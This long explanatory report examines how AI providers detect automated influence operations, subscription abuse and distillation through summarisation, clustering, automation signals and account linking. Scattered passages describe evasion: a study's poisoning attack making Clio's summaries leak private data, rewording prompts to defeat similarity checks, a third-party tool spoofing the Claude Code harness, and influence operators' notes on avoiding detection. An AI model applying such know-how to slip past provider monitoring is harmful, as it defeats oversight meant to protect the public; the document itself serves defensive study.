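Hierarchical summarisation keeps a description of each interaction instead of a single number. A model first condenses the prompt and reply, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the outside world and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of summaries, most often all from one user, fit into a single prompt, and a model writes a report on the whole set. The report breaks down the kinds of use, discusses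 possible harms and cites representative interactions.

The model also assigns the report one of several harm levels, using definitions and examples that Anthropic supplies, and the level determines which reports staff review. A reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to show a violation, then reads the cited prompts and a random selection. The random selection is a useful precaution because a model asked to support its own conclusion may cite unusually incriminating examples.

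Anthropic's staff compared summaries of individual interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. At 96% accuracy, about twelve summaries in a set of 300 would not be accurate enough. That matters little if the other 288 describe the same spam campaign, but it could matter a great deal if the only harmful request is among the twelve. Reports on whole sets are harder to grade. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice but gave no percentage.

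The model can also flag harms that the instructions don't specifically cover, as it did in one case with attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful use the researchers had seen was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

The best method depends on how the operator spreads the work. LKM's single account would have contained plenty of material for hierarchical summarisation, with article after article in the same format for newsrooms in different countries. AkiraBot's two keys would also have provided enough material. The operator in Gaibandha may have left too little in each account to summarise, so comparing accounts would probably have been more useful.

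### How Anthropic has used the two methods since

In April 2025, Anthropic credited both methods with helping to catch an influence operation. The operation, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), was a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. The service used Claude to write replies in character and to decide when each account should like, share, comment on or ignore someone else's post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though none of the content went viral.

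Anthropic writes that Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers together let it detect, investigate and ban the accounts in that report. It doesn't say which of them first flagged the accounts. That August, Anthropic said hierarchical summarisation helps it spot activity such as automated influence operations, whose requests may appear to break the rules only when taken together. This is the clearest public statement that the company uses the method against unattended publishing, but Anthropic didn't say how many operations were caught or missed.

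By August 2026, Anthropic had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside groups design studies with the research version. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the trial, in which Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each received results from about 250,000 conversations. When a study finds clusters that show violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. The results can suggest where to look for abuse, but they don't identify accounts.

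OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have also built systems to sort and summarise their users' conversations for research. OpenAI's system, for example, assigns each conversation to predefined categories. It publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, which is sensible for research but would hide an operator with 29 accounts.

### What grouping misses

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is no use for finding rare behaviour, such as a single extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations. A small publishing operation can be rare in this sense. If Clio sampled one conversation in twenty, it would pick up about five of the hundred known runs from Gaibandha. Because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, even one that fits badly, it might well put those five in a much larger cluster about Bangladeshi politics.

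Clusters also differ between runs on the same data, as Anthropic acknowledges in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). One topic may be split across several clusters, and unrelated small topics may share one. Each conversation gets only one description, although about 10% of those on Claude.ai cover several topics. An operator's conversations might therefore form an obvious group in one run and be scattered in the next, so investigators shouldn't treat the absence of a suspicious cluster as evidence that there is no such operator.

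The labels also need care, because they can overstate harm. Clio's instructions slightly favour descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one, so it may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic accepts that the tool therefore flags too much in order to miss less, and that a label may sound worse than the typical conversation under it. In its original checks, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly match their cluster's description. A label such as "mass production of deceptive articles" would be a good reason to read some of the conversations, but not enough to justify closing every account in the cluster.

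Even an accurate label doesn't show what users intend. Thousands of students may ask about the same novel in exam week, and a popular prompt copied from a website can give strangers' conversations an identical structure. In a privacy test of the 2026 data, outside testers linked a cluster to a well-known open-source program because the cluster's description contained phrases peculiar to that program. The users shared a tool, but nothing suggested that they knew each other. Clio can also miss links between related conversations when an operator divides the work between models from different companies, because it can only compare the conversations that Anthropic holds.

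For these reasons, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic took no automatic action based on clusters alone. In the cases they report, authorised staff read conversations and investigated the accounts before removing them.

### The privacy objection

These systems find a few abusive accounts by processing the conversations of a great many people who are under no suspicion. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find this invasive and trust AI assistants less as a result. They respond partly that Anthropic has disclosed the system, and partly that it reduces the need for people to read conversations. Sumers and colleagues note that having staff read traffic that no classifier has flagged would also raise privacy concerns, and that there is far too much of it to read anyway.

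This reply is fair as far as human readers are concerned, but the safety version lacks the research version's main protection, that no result describes only one person or a handful of people. Anthropic tells customers in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that safety results can be linked to individual accounts. Internal rules about which employees may look at those results protect innocent customers instead, and outsiders can't easily check how well the company follows them.

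The research version of Clio is supposed to produce results that are safe to publish. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that claim in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of the system. They simulated an attacker who knows someone's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the person discussed with the model. The attacker plants conversations designed to land in the same cluster as the target's and to make the system repeat private details in the cluster's description. The researchers mixed artificial target conversations with about 1,000 real chats from a public collection.

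The attack recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always right. The result depended heavily on which models ran the system. With Claude models, an attacker who answered only when sure did so for 17% of targets and was right every time. Larger collections of chats also gave more protection. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, the attack worked on 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

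Clio's last safeguard is a model that checks descriptions for private information. Across all the models tested, the researchers could confidently extract a disease from 163 descriptions, and the checker rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and sex were common details.

Anthropic told the researchers that it accepted the general risk and was exploring better filters and tighter access. For its 2026 data release, it also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users, and they failed. Anthropic called planting conversations "possible, but so difficult" that the effort would far outweigh the reward. The attacker wouldn't know the study's question or its dates, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in a random sample from an enormous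 volume of traffic.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or their acquaintances, may know a study's design in advance, and that Anthropic's audit didn't consider such an attacker. They add that abusers already send conversations to Claude in bulk, citing Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic is more convincing about ordinary users today, because the attack weakens quickly as the collection grows. The researchers are right that this protection depends on the attack being difficult and isn't guaranteed to any particular person.

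A stronger alternative is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. The researchers ran their attack on a system of this kind, again with Claude models, at two settings that were both loose by the usual standards of the field. At the stricter setting, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% on Clio. The noise also makes the results less useful, for instance by leaving out topics. Differential privacy would be especially unsuitable for abuse detection, because noise that hides one person's conversations would also tend to hide a small operator's.

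The attack is less of a threat to the safety version, because outsiders never see its results. But both of Anthropic's methods depend on a model's summary of text that the customer wrote, and a customer who can influence what a summary reveals may also be able to make an abusive request look harmless. Sumers and colleagues kept the exact wording of their summariser's instructions secret to reduce the risk of such attacks.

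## Signs of automation in one customer's traffic

Customers usually find it harder to hide automation than to word a request so that its summary looks harmless, because programs tend to send requests for the same number of items, in the same format, under the same instructions. A provider can measure this repetition without deciding whether any article is true.

Providers have published little about which patterns they look for. Anthropic says it built detections after five of its nine influence cases, based on each operation's behavioural signatures, but it rarely describes those signatures. It is most specific about the Bangladeshi operation, where its indicators include the automation scripts and the output format. In the other cases, outsiders can only infer the signature from the features Anthropic chose to describe, and the most striking feature may not be the one that exposed the operation.

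### Batch sizes and output formats

The simplest sign to measure is the number of items a customer requests at a time. In several sessions, one person in Kenya used Claude to produce batches of exactly 50 tweets, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same template, word for word, was also used to advertise Kenyan retail brands, including one promotion disguised as ordinary tweets with a link in every fifth post.

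An assistant planning a month of posts for a bakery would also choose a fixed number and keep to it, and a fixed number doesn't prove that software sent the request. In several of the Kenyan sessions, Claude put the tweets in a small interactive tool with a button for copying them all, which suggests that a person was at the screen.

Output formats are better evidence of software, because some formats exist for programs to read. In every prompt, LKM, the French agency with the invented newsrooms, asked for JSON, a notation that lets a program pick out parts of a reply, such as the headline and the body. It also required web formatting, exact character limits and three or four links per article to other pages on the same site. LKM evidently meant the text to go straight into a page template, and Anthropic says the agency designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings.

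A provider could measure how rigid a customer's prompt format is by removing the topic from each prompt and checking how much of the rest is identical. But an online shop might send much the same prompt, including the links, to generate its product descriptions. A rigid format is therefore good evidence of a publishing pipeline, but it barely helps a provider judge whether the pipeline is honest.

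### Instructions that recur over hundreds of sessions

A provider can also compare the instructions that open each session. The clearest published case is an account that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its user ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform, with Claude as the underlying model. A master file reused in hundreds of sessions gave Claude a mission to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" through a coordinated campaign in the region and on both sides of the Atlantic.

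The user pursued this mission in five ways at once:

- running about 300 fake influencer accounts on social media
- publishing state-written human rights reports under a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one
- writing testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, worded so that neither speech mentioned the UAE
- compiling files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists
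- compiling dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan

Anthropic contradicts itself about whether the ghost-written testimony was delivered. In its overview of trends, it describes testimony delivered in a live session of the Council, but in its account of the case, it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

Software can detect a recurring file with little computation, since an almost exact match is enough. But nearly every application built on a model sends the same instructions with each request. A bank's help desk may send one page of rules thousands of times a day. Deadshot differs in the text of the file, which stated the mission and named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. Repetition makes such a text stronger evidence, because a novelist or a student might give a model that mission once but would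 be unlikely to do so in hundreds of sessions alongside files on real politicians.

Even when hundreds of sessions use the same instructions, a person may be taking part in each one. Anthropic describes one user managing all five lines of work and does not say that any of them ran unattended.

Reused instructions also suggest how much of an operation the provider has not seen. Templates and standing instructions reused by a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic led Anthropic to conclude that the operators had done most of their planning before they sent Claude any prompt.

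### Regular timing

A scheduled program sends requests at set times and can run day and night. Providers can measure the gaps between requests, the hours of activity and the daily total. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) puts one person's daily use at dozens to hundreds of prompts, whereas a coding agent working alone can make thousands of requests.

Regular timing is an obvious sign of automation, but none of Anthropic's nine influence cases describes when requests arrived. The best timing evidence in them comes from the published pages. On 11 September 2025, LKM's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The requests to Claude could have arrived hours earlier and at irregular intervals. If a customer uses batch processing, the requests arrive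 together, so there are no gaps to measure.

Plenty of harmless software runs on a schedule, including some that its owner has forgotten. In *Rgent Appeal*, a post on Google's developer forum, a suspended customer says that a scheduled task kept sending requests to a Google model after the customer had removed the settings for it.

### Requests for code that posts or logs in

If an operator has the model write the rest of the pipeline, the provider may learn what happens to the text after the model generates it. The upload script in the Bangladeshi case is one example. Anthropic found a much larger example at BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold an election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. The company used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build dashboards for about a thousand fake X accounts.

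The software "warmed up" each account by making it look real for a while before it joined a campaign. It regularly renewed the account's network address and its cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a returning browser. One setting controlled how many artificial views to give a target, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account.

Automatic posting is weak evidence on its own. A restaurant that posts its lunch menu online every morning may need code that logs in and publishes, as does any company that sells scheduling tools, and programmers routinely test their own login pages with scripts. The combination in the Malaysian case is much stronger evidence, because the warm-up period, the changing addresses and the false view counts all serve to deceive X. Such code can also break Anthropic's rules, whatever the accounts later post.

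Anthropic says its "internal detections" found the company, but does not say whether they flagged the code, the fabricated dossiers the company also requested, or something else.

### Persona files and the service that ran a hundred accounts

The commercial influence service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025 managed each of its fake personas with structured JSON files, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site that quotes Anthropic's full report. This let the operator track and update each persona's attributes, past engagement and promoted themes across many accounts at once.

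Anthropic called the operation novel because Claude decided what the accounts should do as well as what they should write. Claude based these decisions on the client's political aims. It also wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting pictures.

Anthropic has not published the requests. A model starts each API request with no memory of earlier ones, so each request probably contained a persona's details, someone else's post and the four possible actions (like, share, comment or ignore). With over a hundred accounts, the same decision would recur constantly with a different persona and post each time, which would make the pattern unusually recognisable.

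The Hacker News reports at least four campaigns. Some accounts promoted the UAE as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others supported Albanian figures or praised development projects and politicians in Kenya. The campaigns also targeted Europeans with material on energy security and Iranians with material on cultural identity. The clients were all outside the United States. The campaigns resembled the work of states, but Anthropic did not confirm a link to any government. The operator preferred moderate opinions and long-lived accounts to viral posts, and told the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm when anyone accused them of being bots.

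Persona files have many legitimate uses. A game studio may need a hundred villagers with different opinions, marketing departments invent typical customers, and social scientists simulate online arguments. These characters normally talk to each other or to people who know they are fictional. A company's social media team asks a model to reply to real people's posts, but it answers in the company's name. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for a hundred characters with different politics all deciding how to react to real posts, and harder still to find one for the instruction about bot accusations.

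### Viktor, an agent with its own memory

A persona file describes whom the model should imitate. An agent can also keep its own files, which can replace much of the direction a person would otherwise give. Anthropic found such an agent, called "Viktor", in an operation it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to the group's political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran.

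The people involved shared a platform where each workspace had long-term memory files, to which they gradually added lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One of them loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. Anthropic says the memory files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session.

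The operation's most intrusive work was impersonating a real activist. Its members had the agent clone his Telegram account and read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic can tell, did not know an AI was involved. The operation also collected material from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran, and used about 52,000 archived messages from the conversations to build psychological dossiers on dozens of them. An automated pipeline ran networks of Instagram accounts on coordinated schedules. Their first posts left out the MEK's name so they would pass for neutral news.

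In the provider's records, an agent like this would probably produce sessions that begin with the same stored text and continue for many steps with little or nothing typed by a person. A coding agent that reads its project notes and works through the night produces the same pattern. Lists of banned words and approved sources are also ordinary, since most newspapers have both. Notes on how to avoid detection by social media companies are a stronger sign, because newspapers do not usually keep them.

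Viktor also had supervisors. A dedicated committee approved material, and correctors passed content to managers through a formal process. At least four of the people running the campaign worked for the National Council's official media outlets. Although the agent could work for whole sessions without direction, its output might still go through more checks than a small newspaper could manage.

### Whether anyone reviews the output

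Viktor's committee shows that a lack of visible review in a customer's traffic is weak evidence that nobody reviews the output. A person can direct a model beforehand by writing its memory files and check the results afterwards in another program. An editor who reads every article in a publishing system and then presses a button leaves no mark in the provider's records. Traffic can reveal that review exists if people write about it, and Anthropic probably knew about the committee because its members' notes and messages passed through Claude.

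Volume is also a poor guide to whether a person reviews the articles, at least at the scale of the published cases. At two minutes each, reading LKM's 8,913 known articles would take about 297 hours (8,913 × 2 ÷ 60), or a little over seven working weeks. One editor could have done it, but would have needed to read about 20 languages. To rule out human review by volume alone, a provider would need to see a customer publish far more than that. The provider sees only requests, which may overstate how much is published because a customer might generate ten versions of an article and publish one.

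Code is better evidence, because a script that sends the model's reply directly to a website gives nobody a chance to stop a bad item. Anthropic judged that the Bangladeshi operation ran "semi-autonomously with minimal human oversight", and the scripts support that. But the videos waited in a cloud folder, where the operator could have watched them and deleted some.

Traffic from people who edit with a model tends to look different from automated traffic, because they paste in a source, ask for a shorter version, object to a phrase and ask again. The people using the four accounts that fed Russian state media worked in newsrooms that used Claude this way. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition politicians' posts into Russian articles, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti.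 A contractor, supervised by a presenter and producer at Sputnik Mundo, used Claude to write Spanish articles from Telegram posts. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it to produce screen captions, voiceover scripts and headlines for live broadcasts, drawing on newswires, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service. Russian television aired at least one of the results.

Anthropic describes Claude's role there as a sub-editor in an existing, professionally edited workflow. Each staff member could produce much more than before, but people still chose the stories and handled the copy. Their involvement did not improve accuracy. In one case, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats, which an unattended pipeline might have published, and present everything as confirmed.

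Anthropic says its internal detections found these four accounts, although they were among the least automated of its influence cases. Something other than automation therefore probably triggered the detections, perhaps the instructions about framing and sources. A provider that looked only for scripts and schedules could have missed the operation whose output reached the largest established audiences.

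### Subscriptions driven by outside software

In early 2026, Anthropic and Google acted against automation that had nothing to do with propaganda. Both sold flat-rate subscriptions for use with their own programs, but subscribers had begun to connect their accounts to outside software, such as the coding agent OpenCode and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work unattended for long periods. They did this largely to save money. A programmer quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of API access, while Anthropic's Max subscription cost $200.

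According to VentureBeat, OpenCode labelled its requests so that they appeared to come from Claude Code. On 9 January, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, announced that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". A harness is the software that drives a model. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reports that he justified the block by saying the outside tools created unusual traffic patterns and did not send the telemetry that the official program sends. He did not say exactly how Anthropic recognised the tools, but a request labelled "Claude Code" that lacks Claude Code's telemetry would be easy to spot.

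Anthropic's abuse filters also automatically banned some users' accounts, which Shihipar acknowledged was an error. By 10 January, the company had lifted all the bans it knew of.

Google followed in February with suspensions from Antigravity, its coding product. Varun Mohan, who runs it, blamed a large increase in "malicious usage" that had degraded the service for others. He said Google had blocked accounts that mostly used something other than the product itself, and that in many cases over 90% of the traffic came through a proxy, software that passed on requests from another program (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Public statements are rarely this specific about a sign of automation and its approximate level. The proxy share measures where requests came from, regardless of what they asked for.

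Customers objected to the word "malicious" and to losing, without warning, plans that cost up to $250 a month. Mohan said the suspensions affected only access to Antigravity, but some users reported losing Gemini CLI, a related tool, and a few said Google had disabled their entire accounts. On 27 February, Google announced that it was welcoming back everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. It kept the ban on such tools and added three names, including OpenClaw, to its published guidance.

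Appeals on Google's forum show how a provider can misread the signs, though the appeals give only the customers' side. In *Appeal*, a subscriber describes two suspensions. The first seemed to be due to OpenClaw, which the subscriber had already removed, and Google restored access in three days. The subscriber blames the second on an extension for monitoring usage limits, which had been automatically sending messages to trigger early resets. The case was still unresolved on 21 May. If this account is true, Google correctly detected that software had sent the requests but mistakenly, though understandably, treated the customer as a deliberate repeat offender. The same is true of the customer with the forgotten scheduled task.

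Anthropic moved from blocking third-party harnesses to charging for their use. It told subscribers in an email, reproduced in the forum post *Tell HN*, that from 4 April subscriptions would no longer cover these tools, starting with OpenClaw, and that customers could pay for this use separately. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* dates the change to 5 April and reports that Anthropic cited unsustainable demand. In May, Anthropic announced a monthly credit for such tools, but according to its page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, it paused the planned changes on 15 June and let third-party apps keep using subscription limits for the time being.

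According to the same help page, updated on 7 October, subscribers can use their plans to run Claude from their own scripts through two official routes, a toolkit for building agents and a command for Claude Code. Anthropic sets the limits of personal plans on the assumption of "ordinary, individual usage". Scripted requests from a personal account are therefore no longer enough to show a violation of its access rules. Anthropic also has to establish which program sent them, for whom and in what quantity. These questions do not arise for an operator who pays for the API, which is meant for scripted use.

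## Linking accounts to the same operator

An operator can split the work among several API accounts so that the others keep running if the provider bans one. Investigators therefore infer which accounts belong to the same operator, a practice called account linking. They also link websites and social media profiles, because some operators disguise themselves only outside the provider's systems.

### LKM Company's newsrooms

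LKM Company, a French agency with a single Claude account, ran roughly 70 news sites with paired X accounts, plus more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles and spread them. Anthropic had to show that the same operator ran the sites and X accounts and held the Claude account.

The agency set up the network quickly, which left several traces. It registered the domain names from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Most of the commenting accounts date from June and July of that year, and many have AI-generated profile photos. All the sites ran on what was in effect a single installation of website software. In Anthropic's records, every prompt required the same fixed format.

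Some of these traces are weak evidence, because many people register domains in any ten-week period and unrelated sites often share a hosting company. One customer normally controls a deployment, which is probably why Anthropic singled out the deployment's identifier as the indicator that ties the network to one account. Even so, a web designer might also keep the sites of seventy village football clubs on one deployment. The shared deployment shows who ran LKM's sites, but the evidence of deceit is in the invented reporters and the content.

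Anthropic found that the agency slanted the same story differently for each audience, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated regions without their original context. Its sites focused mainly on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and took different sides in different places. Anthropic concluded that the agency wrote for whoever paid it.

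Anthropic linked the network to an agency but couldn't establish who the agency's customers were. The network published 318 articles about Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and on its conflict with Rwanda. In the first weeks, most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts had ties to Congo. Anthropic thinks one or more customers may have had a stake in the conflict, but it found no evidence that a government directed the work.

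### How long the network ran

Anthropic says it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", when the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. This could mean that investigators noticed the articles that day, or found them months later and saw when they were published. Anthropic says it identified the Claude account through continuing investigations into influence operations in the region.

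Since Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 to August 2026, the ban came at least 81 days, and perhaps almost a year, after those articles appeared. We can't infer from this how long detection took, because Anthropic doesn't say when the account first used Claude, when it first drew suspicion or when it was banned. Investigators may also have left the account open while they mapped the network.

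The date of the report is no better guide, because it also reflects whatever time Anthropic spent investigating, writing and coordinating with others. The report was public by 11 September 2026, exactly a year after the Congo articles, when the Turkish news site bianet covered another of its cases in *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026). Anthropic describes its disruption of LKM as early, and it was early in the sense that the sites had almost no real readers, though they had already published nearly nine thousand articles.

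### Comparing prompts word by word

When an operator does spread work over several accounts, the provider can compare the prompts. A simple method splits each prompt into short overlapping sequences of words and measures how many the prompts have in common. Take these two, from different accounts:

- Write a 300-word news article about cobalt exports for local readers
- Write a 300-word news article about coffee exports for local readers

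Counting "300-word" as one word, each prompt has eleven words and therefore nine three-word sequences, beginning with "Write a 300-word" and "a 300-word news". The prompts share six of them. The other three sequences in each prompt contain "cobalt" or "coffee". The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of different sequences in the two prompts together:

6 ÷ (9 + 9 − 6) = 0.5

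A one-word difference lowers the similarity less when the template is longer. If two 500-word prompts differ by one word in the middle, their similarity is 495 ÷ 501, or about 0.99. An operator can reduce it by making small changes throughout. Changing every tenth word lowers it to about 0.54, and changing every third word lowers it to zero.

Rewording the prompt also defeats the method. "Draft a short local story on coffee exports in 300 words" is a request for much the same article as the coffee prompt above but shares no three-word sequence with it. Clio, which groups conversations by meaning, would probably put the two in the same cluster, along with requests from honest customers who wanted an article about coffee exports.

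A million prompts form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. A standard shortcut is MinHash, in which software gives every word sequence a pseudo-random number and keeps the lowest number from each prompt. The chance that two prompts have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. If the software repeats this with a hundred different numberings, the share of matches gives a fair estimate of that similarity. The software can also look up prompts with matching numbers instead of comparing every pair. Google's "shingles" are fragments of the same general kind as these word sequences, though Google doesn't say how it compares them.

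People outside the provider can see only the published text, and AI has made it harder to link accounts by comparing that text. Investigators had caught most earlier networks through "copy-pasta", text that many accounts repeat word for word. In 2024, allAfrica carried a report on a network supporting Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, that used ChatGPT to write posts that were similar but rarely identical. A provider can still compare the instructions used to generate such posts, and in AkiraBot's case those instructions changed little.

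Identical published text is also weaker evidence of a shared operator than it looks. The news site openDemocracy found two Congolese outlets that had run the same article about the businessman Dan Gertler, each crediting its own "editorial staff", with slight differences only in the opening paragraph. The articles evidently had a common source, but a press office could have sent the text to two separate publications.

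### Publishing at the same moment

Near-identical articles seem more suspicious if they also appear within minutes of each other. Suppose n posts appear at random moments in a day, independently of one another. The chance that all of them fall within some window lasting a fraction w of the day is:

n·w^(n−1) − (n−1)·w^n

If a given post is the earliest, the probability that the other n−1 posts all fall within the window it starts is w^(n−1). Any of the n posts could be the earliest, so we multiply by n. The remaining term is a small correction for cases where the earliest post is so late in the day that midnight cuts the window short.

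Three minutes is 1/480 of a day. For five posts, the formula gives about 0.000000000094, or roughly 1 in 10 billion. (Five is only an illustration, since Anthropic doesn't say how many of LKM's sites took part.)

This figure applies to five posts that someone chose before looking at the times, but an investigator usually searches a large collection for coincidences. If seventy unrelated sites each published five articles a day at random moments, their 350 articles would form more than 42 billion groups of five. On an average day, about four of those groups would fall within three minutes by chance. The articles in them would cover different subjects, however, so matching text matters more than matching times.

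News sites also tend to publish at the same time, because an election result or an earthquake sends every newsroom to work at once, and many papers automatically publish copy from the same news agency. Suppose five papers receive an agency story together, and each paper's software posts it at a random moment in the next ten minutes. The window is now three minutes out of ten, so w is 0.3, and the chance that all five post within three minutes of each other rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 3%. With thirty agency stories a day, this would happen about once a day on average.

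The timing of LKM's articles could have had an innocent explanation on its own, because news agencies also cover the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. An innocent explanation is less likely because the sites also adjusted their tone for each region, credited reporters who didn't exist and ran behind one deployment. An investigator shouldn't multiply the small probabilities of the timing and the deployment, because the two are partly dependent. One piece of software that serves seventy sites can easily update them all at once, whether or not the newspapers are honest.

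### A network of paid articles in China

*GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of a much larger network, used both titles and timing. It examined "generative engine optimisation", a service in which a vendor publishes articles recommending a client's product on platforms that AI assistants search. The client hopes the assistants will repeat the recommendation. The researchers worked from public pages and measured whether accounts coordinated, not whether a model wrote the articles.

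They began by paying a vendor for two articles about a company that didn't exist, which gave them two accounts that certainly sold such placements. A model read the titles on those accounts and proposed the names of other clients. The researchers then searched three Chinese platforms (Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai) for the rarer names, examined the accounts they found, and repeated the process with the new accounts. An account counted as part of the network if it was still publishing in 2025 or later and showed at least one of three signs:

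- It promoted at least two clients.
- It shared a title for the same client with another account, either exactly or with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that did the same.

The researchers compared titles by their four-character sequences, which suits a language written without spaces between words. Their rule accepted 3,755 accounts. They collected the articles of 2,016, set aside 31 genuine news outlets and analysed the remaining 1,985, which had published an estimated 466,357 paid placements. Only 11% of these placements have a known client's name in the title. For the rest, the researchers inferred payment from the title's wording, a classifier or the account's history.

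To test the rule, one person labelled a sample of Bilibili accounts after reading the complete list of each account's articles, without seeing the signs. Of these, 72 received a definite label:

| | Rule accepted the account | Rule rejected the account |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as part of the network | 60 | 5 |
| Labelled as ordinary | 5 | 2 |

Precision is the share of accepted accounts that belonged to the network, and recall is the share of the network's accounts that the rule accepted. Both are 60 ÷ 65, or 92.3%. These figures are less impressive than they sound because almost all the accounts in the sample belonged to the network. Accepting all 72 accounts would have given 90.3% precision and 100% recall. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven are too few to show how often it wrongly accepts ordinary accounts.

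That figure matters most to a provider because most of its customers are ordinary. Any freelance copywriter promotes at least two clients. The rule also accepted 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles. It was useful in the study because the search for rare client names had already reduced the number of candidates.

The timing tests are more convincing. For each of the less well-known clients, the researchers measured how often accounts posted about the client in the same weeks. They then shifted each account's calendar by a random amount, which preserved the account's posting rhythm but broke any connection with the timing of the others. On Bilibili, the typical client's accounts overlapped in 61.5% of their active weeks, compared with 29.4% after the shift. This test is fairer than one that assumes accounts post at random moments, but it doesn't rule out shared events. Independent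 reviewers who all write in the week of a product launch would also overlap more than they would after the shift.

The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five identical titles. The typical copy appeared 32 minutes after the original. When the researchers drew each copy's date at random from the same client's other placements on that platform, the typical gap was 282 days. The random dates came from the client's own campaigns, so a launch can't explain the 32-minute gap. One pair shared 737 titles, 99% of them published within an hour of each other. Software that automatically reposts articles could still produce this pattern for two separate owners, and the researchers say that the timing does not identify the operator.

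The network is probably larger than what the researchers found, because their search reached only accounts with a known client's name in a title. They estimate that they found about 66% of the accounts that such searches could reach on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai. They treat the accounts as one operation, but several vendors renting the same accounts would leave much the same evidence.

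In March 2026, a national television broadcast exposed the trade, and many accounts later replaced ranked lists with other kinds of articles. But these accounts still shared templates and posted about the same clients together. Tang and colleagues therefore advise platforms to screen accounts instead of articles.

### Account networks used to copy models

Providers have said much more about linking accounts where the operator was trying to copy the model itself through distillation, which means training one AI model on the replies of another. Distillation is a standard technique, but Anthropic forbids unauthorised use of Claude for it and doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

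DeepSeek used accounts that sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which software distributes requests so that no single account carries too many. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, mixed different types of account, so its campaign was harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic attributed the campaign to Moonshot because metadata attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

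Anthropic gives an example of a typical prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. A consultancy might send the same prompt, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

In a later case, Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were split evenly, each account sent about 56, or fewer than six a day, which is less than many people who use Claude at work send in a morning.

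An investigator can link any two accounts that share a payment card, a template or some other detail. Joining the 29 Bangladeshi accounts into one group would take as few as 28 links, although there are 406 possible pairs. An operator's slips can therefore connect the whole group even if most pairs of accounts share nothing. One mistaken link can also join two unrelated groups of customers, so rare details are much safer to use. A card that pays for two accounts is good evidence that they have the same operator, but a network address shared by thousands of VPN customers is very weak evidence.

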